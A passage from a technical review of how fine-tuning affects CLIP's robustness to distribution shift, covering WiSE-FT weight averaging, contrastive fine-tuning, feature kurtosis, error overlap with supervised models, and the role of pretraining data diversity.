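WiSE-FT's equal mixture of the zero-shot and fully fine-tuned models is the best classifier in the table, with higher accuracy than either model on ImageNet and on average across the shifted tests. It recovers only part of zero-shot CLIP's unusual effective robustness. The mixture is still 10 points lower on that measure because ordinary ImageNet models also do better on shifted tests as their ImageNet accuracy rises.

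The mixture benefits from differences between the two models' errors. In the version with the linear classifier, Wortsman and colleagues found that the zero-shot and fitted classifiers disagreed, with one of them right, more often than two linear classifiers fitted to different halves of ImageNet. The fitted classifier favored its top choice by a larger margin than the zero-shot classifier did on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but by a smaller margin on the shifted sets. When the two disagreed, the average therefore tended to follow the model better suited to the images. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues had found the same advantage when they combined CLIP with a ResNet-50.

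WiSE-FT also worked on a vision transformer pretrained on JFT's class labels, so the method does not depend on captions or a contrastive loss. With α = 0.8, it was 2.2 points more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning on the shifted sets and within 0.2 points of it on ImageNet.

Chopra and colleagues got less consistently good results with WiSE-FT. With ViT-B/16, it scored 82.5% on ImageNet, slightly above ordinary fine-tuning, and recovered most of the lost accuracy on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, reaching 75.1% and 47.6%. With ViT-B/32, it recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy on ImageNet-A but only about 3 of the 8 points lost on ImageNet-R, and it scored almost 5 points below ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet.

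The fine-tuning loss also matters. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* keeps CLIP's contrastive loss and uses sentences with class names as captions. In the 2026 comparison, ViT-B/16 scored 71.4% on ImageNet-R and 48.1% on ImageNet-A with this method, compared with 65.6% and 36.6% with ordinary fine-tuning. Its ImageNet accuracy was also higher, at 82.6%. This fits Tu and colleagues' finding that contrastive fine-tuning preserves CLIP's shape bias.

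Small changes in fine-tuning settings can have effects of similar size. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 with two learning rates, one ten times the other. The resulting models differed by 0.3 points on ImageNet and by up to 8 points on the shifted test sets. The losses on shifted sets in any one study therefore depend partly on its fine-tuning settings, and they don't show up in ImageNet accuracy.

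### Traces in the image features

Crabbé and colleagues looked for something in CLIP's features that disappears along with robustness. In most of the robust zero-shot models, a few numbers in the feature vector were far larger than the rest. They measured this with kurtosis. For a feature vector h with n components, mean μ and standard deviation σ,

kurtosis = (1/n) Σᵢ ( (hᵢ − μ) / σ )⁴

Kurtosis depends on the fourth power of each component's deviation from the mean, so a few extreme values dominate it. Normally distributed components have a kurtosis of about 3. Many zero-shot CLIP models had a kurtosis far above 3, but supervised ImageNet models and CLIP models trained on ImageNet-Captions did not. Fine-tuning on ImageNet removed the extreme values, and when the researchers moved the weights gradually from zero-shot to fine-tuned, kurtosis and effective robustness fell together.

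However, the extreme values cannot be necessary for robustness, because the fine-tuned models no longer had them but kept significant effective robustness on the five shifted sets for almost all pretraining datasets. This is consistent with the loss on ImageNet-V2, since the average over the five sets also includes drawings, toys and unusual photographs, on which fine-tuned CLIP models still do better than ordinary ImageNet models.

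### Errors on individual photographs

These averages could change without CLIP's errors becoming more like a supervised model's. Two studies measured how much these errors overlap on ordinary ImageNet photographs, both using CLIP models with a linear classifier.

In Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues' data, the classifier made CLIP's errors more like those of supervised models, but a clear difference remained. Kappa with the ResNet-50 rose from about 0.4 to 0.54 for the smaller CLIP model and 0.48 for the larger one, still below the values for supervised networks with other architectures. The 0.48 slightly understates the larger model's change, because its accuracy of 85% limits its kappa with the ResNet-50 to about 0.73.

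Andreassen and colleagues found much the same with dominance probability, the share of photographs that only the less accurate model of a pair gets right. Fitting a linear classifier to a CLIP ViT-B/32 brought it closer to standard ImageNet models, but its dominance probabilities remained higher than theirs. CLIP's were also slightly higher on average than those of a fully trained BiT model, although BiT had kept slightly more effective robustness. So a model can lose its unusual robustness on ImageNet-V2 and still make unusual errors.

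The researchers suspected that captions, the contrastive loss or the web images caused the remaining difference. Architecture could also have caused it, because this CLIP model is a vision transformer and the standard models came from a 2019 collection that predates vision transformers.

In the same study, all the standard models misclassified the same 4.8% of ImageNet's test photographs. Zero-shot CLIP classified about 8% of these correctly. A BiT model whose fine-tuning was stopped when its robustness peaked got 10% right, or 237 photographs from 198 classes. The researchers looked through all 237 and saw no common pattern.

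Neither study measured kappa or dominance for a CLIP model whose encoder had also been fine-tuned. ImageNet-A is a partial substitute because its makers selected photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong, so any photograph CLIP gets wrong is one the ResNet-50 also got wrong. In the 2026 comparison, the zero-shot ViT-B/16 gets 49.9% of these photographs wrong and the fine-tuned version gets 63.4% wrong, even though fine-tuning lowered the error rate on ordinary ImageNet from 32% to 19%. For Wortsman and colleagues' ViT-L/14, the error rate on ImageNet-A rises from 22% to 35% with full fine-tuning but only to 24% with the linear classifier.

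Full fine-tuning makes CLIP fail more often on ImageNet-A, which contains only photographs that a supervised ResNet-50 gets wrong. These results therefore don't show how fine-tuning changes CLIP's errors on photographs the ResNet-50 gets right. Even when both models fail on the same photograph, they may give different wrong answers.

### What pretraining still contributes

The zero-shot and fine-tuned versions of a CLIP model were pretrained on the same web images and captions with the same loss, but for ViT-B/16 their accuracies on ImageNet-R differ by 12 points. Which images a model gets wrong therefore depends on fine-tuning as well as web pretraining.

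Fine-tuned CLIP still benefits from its pretraining. It scores 65.6% on ImageNet-R, almost 15 points above the supervised ViT-B/16 in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*. Fine-tuning removed a little under half of CLIP's lead on this test.

Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, studied which properties of the pretraining data survive fine-tuning. They fine-tuned networks to identify 182 animal species, using about 130,000 photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. They then compared the networks' scores on new photographs from the same cameras with those on photographs from other cameras.

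The number of pretraining images affected robustness most. Pretraining on 25,000 ImageNet photographs made the fine-tuned models much more robust than training from scratch, while pretraining on 5,000 made almost no difference. The content of the images had surprisingly little effect. Networks pretrained on ImageNet's human-made objects were as robust as those pretrained on its animals, even though the final task contained only animals. Drawing each class from more or fewer subclasses had no effect.

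After fine-tuning on the wildlife task, five CLIP models fell on the same line as networks pretrained on ImageNet. Three were OpenAI transformers trained on 400 million images, and two were ResNet-50s trained on 15 million images from YFCC and LAION. Nguyen and colleagues had found that YFCC and LAION produced different robustness on several ImageNet shifts before fine-tuning, but this difference disappeared on the wildlife task. The OpenAI models had no more effective robustness than the ImageNet networks, despite being trained on about 300 times as much data.

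Ramanujan and colleagues call the CLIP result preliminary, and it may not carry over to ImageNet. The task tests models on photographs from new cameras, with different scenery and lighting, so it could not reveal an advantage on drawings. Models that fall on the same line may still misclassify different animals. Fine-tuned CLIP may also have had unused robustness on this task, since Wortsman and colleagues raised its score on unfamiliar cameras by 6.2 points when they averaged its weights with those of the zero-shot model.
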